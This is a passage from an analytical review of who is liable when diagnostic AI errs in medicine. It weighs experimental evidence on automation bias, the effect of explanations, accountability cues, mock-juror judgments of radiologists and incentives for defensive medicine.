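In the NHS, the hospital trust usually pays any damages. It is liable for its employees' negligence, and its duty of care is non-delegable, meaning that it remains responsible when it gives the work to someone else. Clyde & Co conclude that a trust using diagnostic AI is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. The trust could then try to recover the money from the developer through an indemnity in the purchase contract or under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

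Public opinion leans the same way. In a King's College London survey of 2,093 adults, which Bevan Brittan cites, 34% would hold the individual clinician responsible if AI missed a problem, 24% the trust or hospital, and 6% the technology company. Another 20% favoured shared responsibility. The question was about responsibility in general, so the answers do not show whom people would expect to pay.

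A patient can still receive no compensation. If a clinician reasonably relied on a tool that was wrong, the defence will argue that there was no breach. A non-delegable duty may not help the patient, because it normally makes a trust liable only when someone was careless. If the software does not legally count as a product, the patient then has to prove that the developer was negligent.

Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) suggests that a developer of scan-reading software may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm. The case of the unfamiliar scanner would fit this description well if the developer's own tests had shown a drop in sensitivity. The family would still have to prove causation, for example by showing that the detector would have flagged the bleed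 if the developer had trained it on images from that type of scanner. That would be difficult if nobody had kept the software version that analysed the original scan.

It is less clear how the *Bolam* test applies when no clinician assesses the patient. Mills & Reeve discuss DERM, software that checks skin lesions for signs of cancer. If it finds nothing to worry about, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with little human input. Mills & Reeve suggest that the risk of a missed diagnosis is arguably no greater than when people do the initial assessment. Even if that is true on average, a patient whose cancer DERM missed would have no individual clinician to blame for the assessment and would have to challenge the decision to use DERM, how the service monitored it, or the software itself.

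In June 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care said NHS Resolution was preparing guidance on liability for AI, according to Arab48's *Britain: Doctors may legally bear AI's errors* (2026). Phillips notes that there is no body of case law applying negligence to medical AI, and that courts consider professional guidance when they set the standard of care. Guidance that professional bodies write now on checking AI results could therefore affect whether a court later finds a radiologist negligent.

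## Whether clinicians catch the machine's errors

A court that asks whether a radiologist properly checked the software's output assumes that a proper check could have exposed the error, as does every proposal that leaves a clinician in charge of the result. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong and recording how they respond. Some clinicians ignored almost all of the wrong advice, and others followed most of it.

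In nearly all of these experiments, a clinician who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may not have followed it, because some cases mislead both people and software. To measure the AI's influence, researchers also need to know how often clinicians make that mistake without seeing its advice.

### When a language model gets the diagnosis wrong

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a scan and about 55 words of history. The radiologists typed a diagnosis, either unaided or with advice from GPT-4. The researchers left in the model's own errors and added none. Some radiologists saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, some a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and some step-by-step reasoning towards a single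 diagnosis.

| Advice from GPT-4 | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (may be chance) |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (may be chance) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

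The ranges in the table show how the figure varied with whether the accompanying explanation was itself right or wrong.

Radiologists caught errors least often when the machine gave a ranked list. In seven cases the first item on the list was wrong. Radiologists usually gave it as their diagnosis anyway, although the correct diagnosis was further down the list in three of the seven. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others.

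The experiment did not show how often unaided radiologists would have made the same mistakes as the model. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) make that comparison for a different task in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant transcribed each conversation and suggested diagnoses, which the doctors could see in 140 of the 260 consultations. In the other 120, the assistant still generated suggestions, but the doctors could not see them.

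When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. Much of the agreement with wrong advice would therefore probably have happened anyway, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The assistant helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 75% of consultations with visible suggestions and 65% without. One author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

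The results are less reassuring when researchers plant the errors. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, deliberately altered chatbot advice misled even physicians who had completed a course on AI. He also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Part of the problem may therefore be how doctors respond to any advice when they are unsure.

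### Wrong flags and missed findings on scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested commercial software that marks possible aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with the software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the software had marked something harmless.

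Three trainees with no more than a year's experience of brain imaging rated the harmless spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in seven with it. They also recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times with the software, up from nine without it. Three fully trained neuroradiologists rated the spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software. The trainees did find more of the real aneurysms when they used the software, 100% compared with 69%.

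Earlier work had given a bleaker picture of experts. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions. All of the first ten were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that readers put in the correct category of suspicion:

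| Readers | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how the readers would have done unaided.

The other well-known experiment from 2023, by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA*, did measure clinicians' accuracy without AI. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) gives their baseline accuracy as 73%. A reasonably accurate model raised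 it by 2.9 percentage points. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that the researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and that these lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

Both experiments tested what happens when software suggests something false. In the stroke case, the software instead missed a bleed and suggested nothing, and more recent evidence on this kind of error is worrying. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less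 time when the AI had not marked them, so they were searching less rather than weighing the absence of a mark against what they saw.

Kim and colleagues heard something similar from their radiologists. Many assumed that a commercial product must have been tuned to find nearly everything and worried little about what it might miss. Ten readers are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but the eye-tracking result is directly relevant to the unflagged scan in the stroke case.

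### Rejecting advice that was right

Clinicians also make the opposite error, rejecting the AI's diagnosis when it is correct. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments in which clinicians diagnosed an image of the ear, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right in 95.9% of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33 (31.7%).

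These counts set upper limits on both errors. When clinicians initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in at most a third of the cases where it was wrong and rejected it in at most 16% of the cases where it was right. The exact rates depend on how often the clinician and the AI were both wrong in the rejected cases. Across all 1,300 assessments, seeing the AI's diagnosis led clinicians to correct 384 errors and abandon 46 correct answers.

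Endoscopists did worse in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. The AI's advice corrected a wrong diagnosis about half as often. The published breakdown implies that endoscopists made the right final diagnosis about 81% of the time after correct advice and a little over a third of the time after incorrect advice.

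Clinicians sometimes rejected AI advice that agreed with their own first diagnosis. In the Barrett's study, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis even though the AI supported it. In the ear study, 33 of the 46 lost answers had initially matched the AI's prediction. This may be because clinicians distrusted the AI, or because people often judge the same image differently the second time.

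The two errors need different remedies because a general warning to be sceptical reduces one and increases the other. Suppose a clinician and an AI disagree, and the AI is right in a share *r* of these cases and the clinician in the rest. If a warning makes clinicians reject an extra share *d* of all advice, right and wrong alike, then

$$\text{change in share of correct answers} = d(1-r) - dr = d(1-2r)$$

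With *r* at 80% and *d* at 10%, clinicians would avoid two errors in every 100 disagreements and make eight new ones. The warning improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the disagreements. In the ear study, the AI was right in at least 76% of them, so the warning would have reduced accuracy. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. A hospital might accept eight needless follow-up scans to avoid two fatal bleeds.

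Doctors who accept too much of the AI's advice need a reason to examine the case properly before agreeing, such as a requirement to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. If they reject too much of it, they need evidence that the tool is better than they are at the particular task, and follow-up results that show which rejections were mistaken. Information that separates the AI's good advice from its bad advice helps with both errors. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports Dratsch's suggestion that software show the probability of each output, which would provide this information if the probabilities were accurate.

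Dratsch also said that clinicians who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias. But two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a flag from the software even if they doubted it.

### Experience, workload and rare errors

Experience can protect clinicians from wrong advice, but not reliably. Kim's neuroradiologists were not swayed by false marks, while Dratsch's most experienced readers were right on fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. *AISIM* found no significant difference between general practitioners, trainee radiologists and qualified radiologists in how closely their diagnoses matched an AI's, though the estimates for each group were too imprecise to rule one out. When all of the AI's top three suggestions were wrong, participants' odds of matching them were 3.8 times as high with the tool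 as without it.

The difference between Kim's experts and Dratsch's may come from the task. A neuroradiologist can look at a marked vessel and recognise a normal branch. Assigning a mammogram to one of several categories is more a matter of degree, so a suggestion can change the decision. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

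Experienced clinicians may also give all AI advice less weight, which protects them from bad advice but also makes them miss good advice. In the ear study, professors rejected the AI's diagnosis in 34% of disagreements, compared with 16% for senior trainees and 20% for junior trainees. When they rejected it, professors were right in 11 of 26 cases, no better than senior trainees (14 of 30), while junior trainees were right in only 8 of 48.

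Much less is known about time pressure. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic where overloaded physicians accept whatever the system recommends, which is plausible, but these experiments hardly test it. Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit. Cusacovich and colleagues recorded how many consultations each doctor had completed in the previous two hours. The AI may have improved accuracy less when doctors had been busier, but this could be chance, and it doesn't show whether they caught fewer of the AI's errors. In Kim's experiment, the radiologists spent 136 seconds on each scan with the software and 179 without it. If a hospital responds by giving radiologists more scans, they lose time they might have used to look for what the software missed.

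Rare errors should in principle be harder to catch, because frequent errors give a reader reason to stay suspicious. Most experiments use a much higher error rate than clinicians meet in practice. Dratsch's system was wrong in 30% of the test cases, whereas the software in the stroke example, which is about as accurate as real products, is wrong on about 5% of scans.

However, the overall error rate combines two very different rates. In that example, about half of the flags are wrong, but only one in 180 unflagged scans contains a bleed. Kim's set of scans, half of them with false marks, is therefore fairly similar to a radiologist's flagged scans, but nothing in the experiments resembles the unflagged ones. The eye-tracking researchers deliberately included many errors, so their readers had more reason to be suspicious than a radiologist who has just read 179 clear, correctly unmarked scans.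 The 39% could therefore be too optimistic for routine work, although the researchers may have picked cancers that were unusually hard to see.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* used an error rate somewhat closer to real ones. Its invented AI was wrong on three of 21 images of ear infections and healthy ears. With the AI's advice, the overall accuracy of primary care doctors and medical students rose from 64% to 75%. They did worse on those three images than on the others even without the AI, and the gap widened when they saw its advice. To isolate the effect of how rare the errors are, researchers would have to vary the error rate while keeping the cases the same.

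### Whether explanations expose errors

An explanation should help a clinician catch an error if it reveals a bad reason for the conclusion. Jabbour's experiment tested this directly, because the bad reason was visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a heat map from a model that was presented as diagnosing disease but actually predicted age. The map highlighted the patient's collar bones, ribs and spine. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so a clinician who understood the map had grounds to dismiss the prediction.

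Few clinicians seem to have caught the biased models' errors. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that these models lowered accuracy by 11 points without explanations and by about nine points with them, which was not a reliable improvement. When the model was sound, explanations raised the gain in accuracy from 2.9 to 4.4 points.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning, which ought to be easier to check than a heat map, helps radiologists identify the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with ranked lists. Radiologists followed 30% of wrong advice when it came with step-by-step reasoning and 63–80% when it came as a ranked list. They followed 25–31% when given a bare diagnosis, so the reasoning did not make them better at catching errors than no reasoning at all.

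The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the bare diagnosis must have come mostly from something other than helping radiologists catch errors. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists accepted its correct answers somewhat more readily. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage disappeared. They point out that this excludes the cases in which the format mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured reasoning. The experiment is good evidence against ranked lists, but it is only weak evidence that seeing the model's reasoning helps radiologists notice its mistakes.

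*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from language models improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased responses from the models removed much of the improvement, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

The wider literature is just as mixed. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 53 dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Thirty-eight reported that these made the AI easier to interpret or improved accuracy, while 22 found that the format mattered and that some formats increased mental effort or led users to rely on the AI too much. It is hard to say how often explanations merely make clinicians more confident, because most researchers who measured trust asked people how much they trusted the system, and clinicians can report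 high trust in a tool whether or not it deserves it. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure whether clinicians accept right advice more often and wrong advice less often. So far, explanations have increased acceptance of right advice more dependably than they have reduced acceptance of wrong advice.

### From test cases to clinics

Doctors in these experiments know that they are being tested and that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. Either fact could make them check more or less carefully. They also work with less information than usual. Cusacovich and colleagues barred all reference materials from the unaided consultations and simulated no laboratory tests or scans. A hospital doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis has more ways to check it, such as examining the patient again, looking up an old scan or asking a colleague, but also faces more distractions.

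The way researchers sort cases can also mislead. In the Spanish consultations, AI appeared to improve doctors' performance by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and to worsen it slightly on the easiest. But the researchers classed a case as hard if unaided doctors had done badly on it. Some of those doctors were unlucky, and others would have done better on the same cases even without AI. Part of the pattern is therefore an artefact of this definition, and Cusacovich and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis.

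Clinicians do overrule these systems in practice. *Navigating the Spectrum* compared AI and radiologists on chest X-rays in a clinical setting and found that the AI alone reported 1.7 times as many abnormalities as radiologists using it. The radiologists could consult the side view of the chest, which most such tools ignore. They may have been right to reject most of the extra findings, but comparing their reports with the AI's can't establish that. In colonoscopy, where a false flag can lead the endoscopist to remove harmless tissue, Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas cite a 39% increase in such removals with AI assistance. Endoscopists evidently do not dismiss every false flag, though some removals may reflect caution about growths they could not classify by eye.

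*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics. The researchers tested whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments by comparing their notes from consultations with and without its help. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, which the researchers considered compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. This is weaker evidence about whether doctors catch its errors, because their notes would look much the same overall if they followed a few pieces of bad advice among many sound ones.

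Missed findings are the hardest to study in practice, because one that both the software and the clinician miss may never be discovered. In the prospective study of brain bleeds, radiologists caught all 45 that the software was known to have missed, but any bleed that both missed would not have been counted. Breast screening avoids this problem because a missed cancer often causes symptoms before the next appointment. If AI had made readers in the MASAI trial much less watchful, more of these cancers should have appeared in the group with AI support. Sánchez reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in that group and 1.76 with standard reading, a difference that could be due to chance but gives no sign of harm. This is the best evidence that clinicians and software can work together safely, although it measures only the net effect. Readers may have overlooked some cancers that they would have found alone,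 while the software led them to a larger number that they would have missed.

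## What the threat of blame does to diagnosis

The practical case for holding clinicians responsible is that it gives them a reason to check the AI's output. But a doctor who fears blame may look for the answer that is easiest to defend, which isn't always the most accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that appear to affect the strength of automation bias. Few experiments have varied accountability directly, and most of those are small.

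### Telling physicians who is responsible

Liu and Wu (2026) ran the most direct test in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They recruited licensed hospital physicians through an online research platform and gave each of them five easy and five difficult written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. For each case, the physician gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. Physicians could revise their answer only if the two diagnoses differed.

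The 96 physicians in the analysis were divided into four groups of 24. The control group received no message about responsibility. A second group read that the physician bore full responsibility, and a third read that the physician and the AI's developers shared it equally. Physicians in the fourth group saw cues about accountability when they disagreed with GPT-5.2. Liu and Wu call this condition "dynamic responsibility".

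| Group | Final accuracy | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Reported gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.383 |
| Cues at disagreement | 71.7% | +12.5 points (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.040 |

Telling physicians they were fully responsible made no measurable difference, although the interval is wide enough to include a gain or loss of about nine points. Liu and Wu suggest that liability pressure alone may not be enough to overcome cognitive biases, but their experiment hardly tests that, because no patient could come to harm and no physician faced liability. The control group probably assumed they were responsible anyway, as doctors normally are, so the physicians who were told may have learned nothing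 new.

The drop under equal responsibility could be due to chance (P=.07). If it is real, it fits an old finding in social psychology that people put in less effort when others share the responsibility. Liu and Wu suggest this as an explanation, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

The gain from cues at disagreement is harder to dismiss (P=.004), but its cause is unclear. These physicians agreed with GPT-5.2 and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group did, which alone would have raised their accuracy if GPT-5.2 was usually right. The paper's text and tables don't give the model's own score on the ten cases. GPT-4, a much older model, scored 92% on written cases in the trial of 50 physicians. If GPT-5.2 did about as well here, a physician who always switched to its answer would have got about nine of the ten cases right, far more than the best group did.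 The cues would then have worked by persuading physicians to accept good advice, which is useful but different from the vigilance people hope for when they hold the clinician responsible.

The equal-responsibility group's results don't fit this explanation well. Its members started with similar accuracy to those who saw the cues and revised about as often, but they finished 22 points lower. They must have revised in the wrong cases, which is hard to do if the advice is nearly always right. Separate results for right and wrong advice would resolve this.

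The confidence figures don't fit Liu and Wu's described method, which defines the gap as the absolute difference between confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy, which is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The group with cues got 28% of its diagnoses wrong but had an average gap of only 0.040. For a gap that small when calculated case by case, its members would have needed complete confidence in every right diagnosis and almost none in the wrong ones, below 2 on the original seven-point scale.

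The figures make more sense if they are each group's average confidence minus its average accuracy. Average confidence would then have been about 74% in the control group, 79% under full responsibility, 88% under equal responsibility and 76% with cues. On this reading, the cues barely changed how confident physicians were, and the gap closed because accuracy rose. The measure also wouldn't show whether physicians knew which of their diagnoses were doubtful, because someone who was 70% sure of every answer and right 70% of the time would score a perfect zero.

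The study's other limits matter less. The physicians knew what their group had read about responsibility, which may have affected how willing they were to revise. Liu and Wu registered the study with a clinical trial registry only afterwards, but they had filed their outcomes and analysis plan elsewhere before collecting data. They excluded nine of the 105 enrolled physicians for failing attention checks and ended with exactly 24 in each group. Simple randomisation would produce equal groups about once in 900 attempts, so the platform may have filled the groups to a quota.

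Even if the result holds up, cues wouldn't help with the missed bleed in the stroke case. Neither the software nor the radiologist spots the bleed, so they agree and no cue appears. Liu and Wu acknowledge that cues might also lose their effect with repetition. A radiologist who sees flags all day may soon click past a reminder that a physician reading only ten cases would notice.

### Accountability in the cockpit

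Psychologists asked the same question about pilots in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the kind of task they used. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told those students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.4 of those six on average, compared with 0.2 among students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, even though the gauges contradicted them. They still responded correctly to more events overall than students without it, about 89 compared with 84.

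In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. When they imposed accountability on professional pilots in a flight simulation, however, it had no significant effect on performance. Only the pilots' own sense of accountability was associated with more checking. Feeling accountable may have led them to check more, or pilots who check carefully may describe themselves as accountable.

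In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students the researchers had made accountable.

Accountability may help people who had none before, which would reconcile these results. A student in a laboratory has little reason to care about an imaginary target. Professional pilots and physicians already answer for every flight or diagnosis, so a researcher's instruction adds little. If so, the null results with pilots and physicians are poor evidence that a liability shield would be harmless, because those experiments slightly increased a responsibility that was already large, whereas a shield would reduce it. Physicians have other reasons to check, so the shield's effect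 might be much smaller than the students' results suggest, but none of these experiments measured it.

### How mock jurors judge a disagreement with AI

Radiologists have good reason to think about lawsuits. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* summarises an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years. Diagnostic errors were involved in 71.3% of radiology claims, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Payments in radiology cases averaged $344,197 from 2010 to 2025. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, but the likely verdict affects what each side will accept.

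Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues therefore asked members of the public to act as jurors in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Of the participants, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 read about one who missed lung cancer. According to AuntMinnie, the versions of each case differed only in what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate. The table shows the share who thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care.

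| What participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; false omission rate of 1% disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; false discovery rate of 50% disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag was blamed more than one who had no AI. When the AI also missed the finding, the radiologist was not reliably blamed less than one without AI. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein calls the extra blame an "AI penalty" and suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

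Some of the extra blame is fair, because a flag is a reason to look again. But that reason is weaker when more of the flags are false. Participants who learned that half of the flags are wrong judged the radiologist in the brain bleed case about as they would have without AI. The same information made less difference in the cancer case. Baird and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes differently.

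The leniency that followed disclosure of the false omission rate is less clearly justified. In a hospital where one scan in 100 shows a bleed, a program that never flagged anything would have a false omission rate of 1%. Jurors who hear that figure may think the AI catches 99% of bleeds, and that a bleed it missed must have been nearly impossible to see. They would also need to know the AI's sensitivity to judge how much its failure to flag a scan should count in the radiologist's favour.

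A second experiment again involved a brain bleed flagged by AI, but varied how the radiologist worked. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of a study that *Nature Health* published in March 2026, reports that 282 people each read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and again after seeing the flag. In both versions, the radiologist reported no bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage after receiving the clot-dissolving drug. When the radiologist read the scan once, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist read it twice.

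An independent first read brought the verdict back to roughly where it stood without AI, even though the report was just as wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether this was because the second radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's or because they had looked twice. If participants were rewarding effort, two readings with the flag visible might have done as well. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the finding. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein described a trade-off for radiology practices between longer reading times and lower liability.

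Advice about treatment produces a similar penalty. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard or an unusual dose, and her doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The study included German physicians because court-appointed medical experts, not juries, largely settle such questions in Germany.

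| AI's advice and doctor's response | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All three groups thought worst of the doctor who rejected standard advice. When the advice was unusual, they judged accepting and rejecting it about equally, which matches an earlier American experiment with 2,000 adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. For the German physicians, though, the data don't rule out a difference between the two almost as large as the one for standard advice.

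In these ratings, standard care still protected doctors, but less well when the AI had advised against it. The American participants rated a doctor who gave the standard dose at 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had advised against it.

None of these participants sat through a trial. 2 Minute Medicine (2025) notes that those in the *NEJM AI* study had much less detail than real jurors would. They did not hear opposing experts argue over whether a competent reader would have seen the bleed, or have to persuade 11 other people. The percentages could be quite different in court, so the differences between versions are more informative.

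### The answer that is easiest to defend

Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He says this gives radiologists a reason not to disagree, and that patients suffer anxiety, discomfort and unnecessary tests as a result. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, a study of company managers, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla write that people who must justify a decision often work harder and decide better, but may decide worse if they try to anticipate what the person judging them would prefer.

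Defensive medicine is care that a doctor gives mainly to avoid blame. A flagged spot on a chest X-ray shows how AI could encourage it. Suppose the radiologist looks at the spot, thinks it is almost certainly harmless, and puts the probability of cancer at *q*. A follow-up CT scan costs the patient and the health system *C*, and missing a cancer does harm worth *H*. The scan is worth doing if

$$q > \frac{C}{H}$$

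The radiologist faces different costs. Recommending the scan costs her a few minutes, worth *c*, and a missed cancer costs her *L* on average in legal trouble and damage to her reputation. Looking only at her own interests, she would recommend it if

$$q > \frac{c}{L}$$

If *C* is $500 and *H* is $500,000, both invented figures, the scan is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above one in 1,000. If *c* is $10 and *L* is $50,000, the radiologist protects herself by recommending the scan whenever the chance is above one in 5,000. Scans she recommends when the chance is between those two thresholds are defensive medicine. If a recorded flag makes her 30% more likely to lose a lawsuit, as the brain-bleed verdicts would suggest, *L* rises to $65,000 and her threshold falls to one in 6,500.

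If *L* were small enough, however, she would recommend too few scans, and a greater threat of blame would improve her decisions. In the stroke case, accepting a false flag is also less cautious than it seems, because the family of a patient with a clot could sue over the withheld drug.

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), a theoretical analysis, also considers how the developer responds to liability. In its model, a physician may use AI too little when liability is moderate, because legal worries dominate. When liability is high, the developer has a stronger reason to make the AI accurate, and the physician may then rely on it too much. More liability therefore doesn't always make physicians in the model more cautious about AI, but the model can't show whether real physicians use AI too little or too much.

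### Whether doctors act on the incentive

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest test. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that they believed came from different AI programs but that the researchers had made up. Twelve of the 90 results were wrong. In one session the researchers said they would not save the AI's results, and in another they said the results would stay on record.

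| Radiologists' errors when the AI was wrong | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended a CT scan for a patient without cancer whom the AI had flagged | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Recommended no CT scan for a patient with cancer whom the AI had cleared | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Radiologists followed the AI's false flags more often when they thought there would be a record of their disagreement (P=.03), but the difference was only 5.5 percentage points. That is about two of the 40 readings, which came from five radiologists reading eight false flags each. The analysis excluded a sixth radiologist who had seen through the cover story. Most of the harm came from showing radiologists the wrong result, whether or not it was kept. As Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge, readers in a study don't face real lawsuits, so the effect could be larger in practice.

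The second row of the table shows that radiologists appear to have ordered fewer scans for patients whom the AI had cleared when the results were kept than when they were deleted, although the difference could be chance (P=.13). Radiologists who simply wanted to be safe would have ordered more scans for these patients too, so this looks more like deferring to the AI than ordering extra tests. Deferring may also be a poor legal strategy, since the mock jurors gave little credit to a radiologist who had missed the same thing as the AI unless they also learned the AI's false omission rate.

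Fear of lawsuits changes what doctors say they would do in cases without AI. In *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?*, Daniels and Marneffe (2023) showed videos of consultations to 85 Belgian gynaecologists, obstetricians and orthopaedic specialists. The patients' medical situations stayed the same, but some patients sounded distrustful and others neutral. Physicians who saw a high risk of being sued were 17 percentage points more likely to choose defensive treatment. A recorded AI flag could therefore plausibly have a similar effect, although a software output is a different kind of threat from a suspicious patient.

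No comparable measurement exists for tests that doctors order because of AI. Sánchez calls the claim that AI increases defensive testing an untested hypothesis. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* reports that worries about defending a decision may make psychiatrists defer more to AI, but that direct evidence is limited. A hospital that starts storing AI flags in patients' records could begin to measure the effect on testing by comparing how often its radiologists ordered follow-up scans for flags they considered false before the change and how often they did so afterward.

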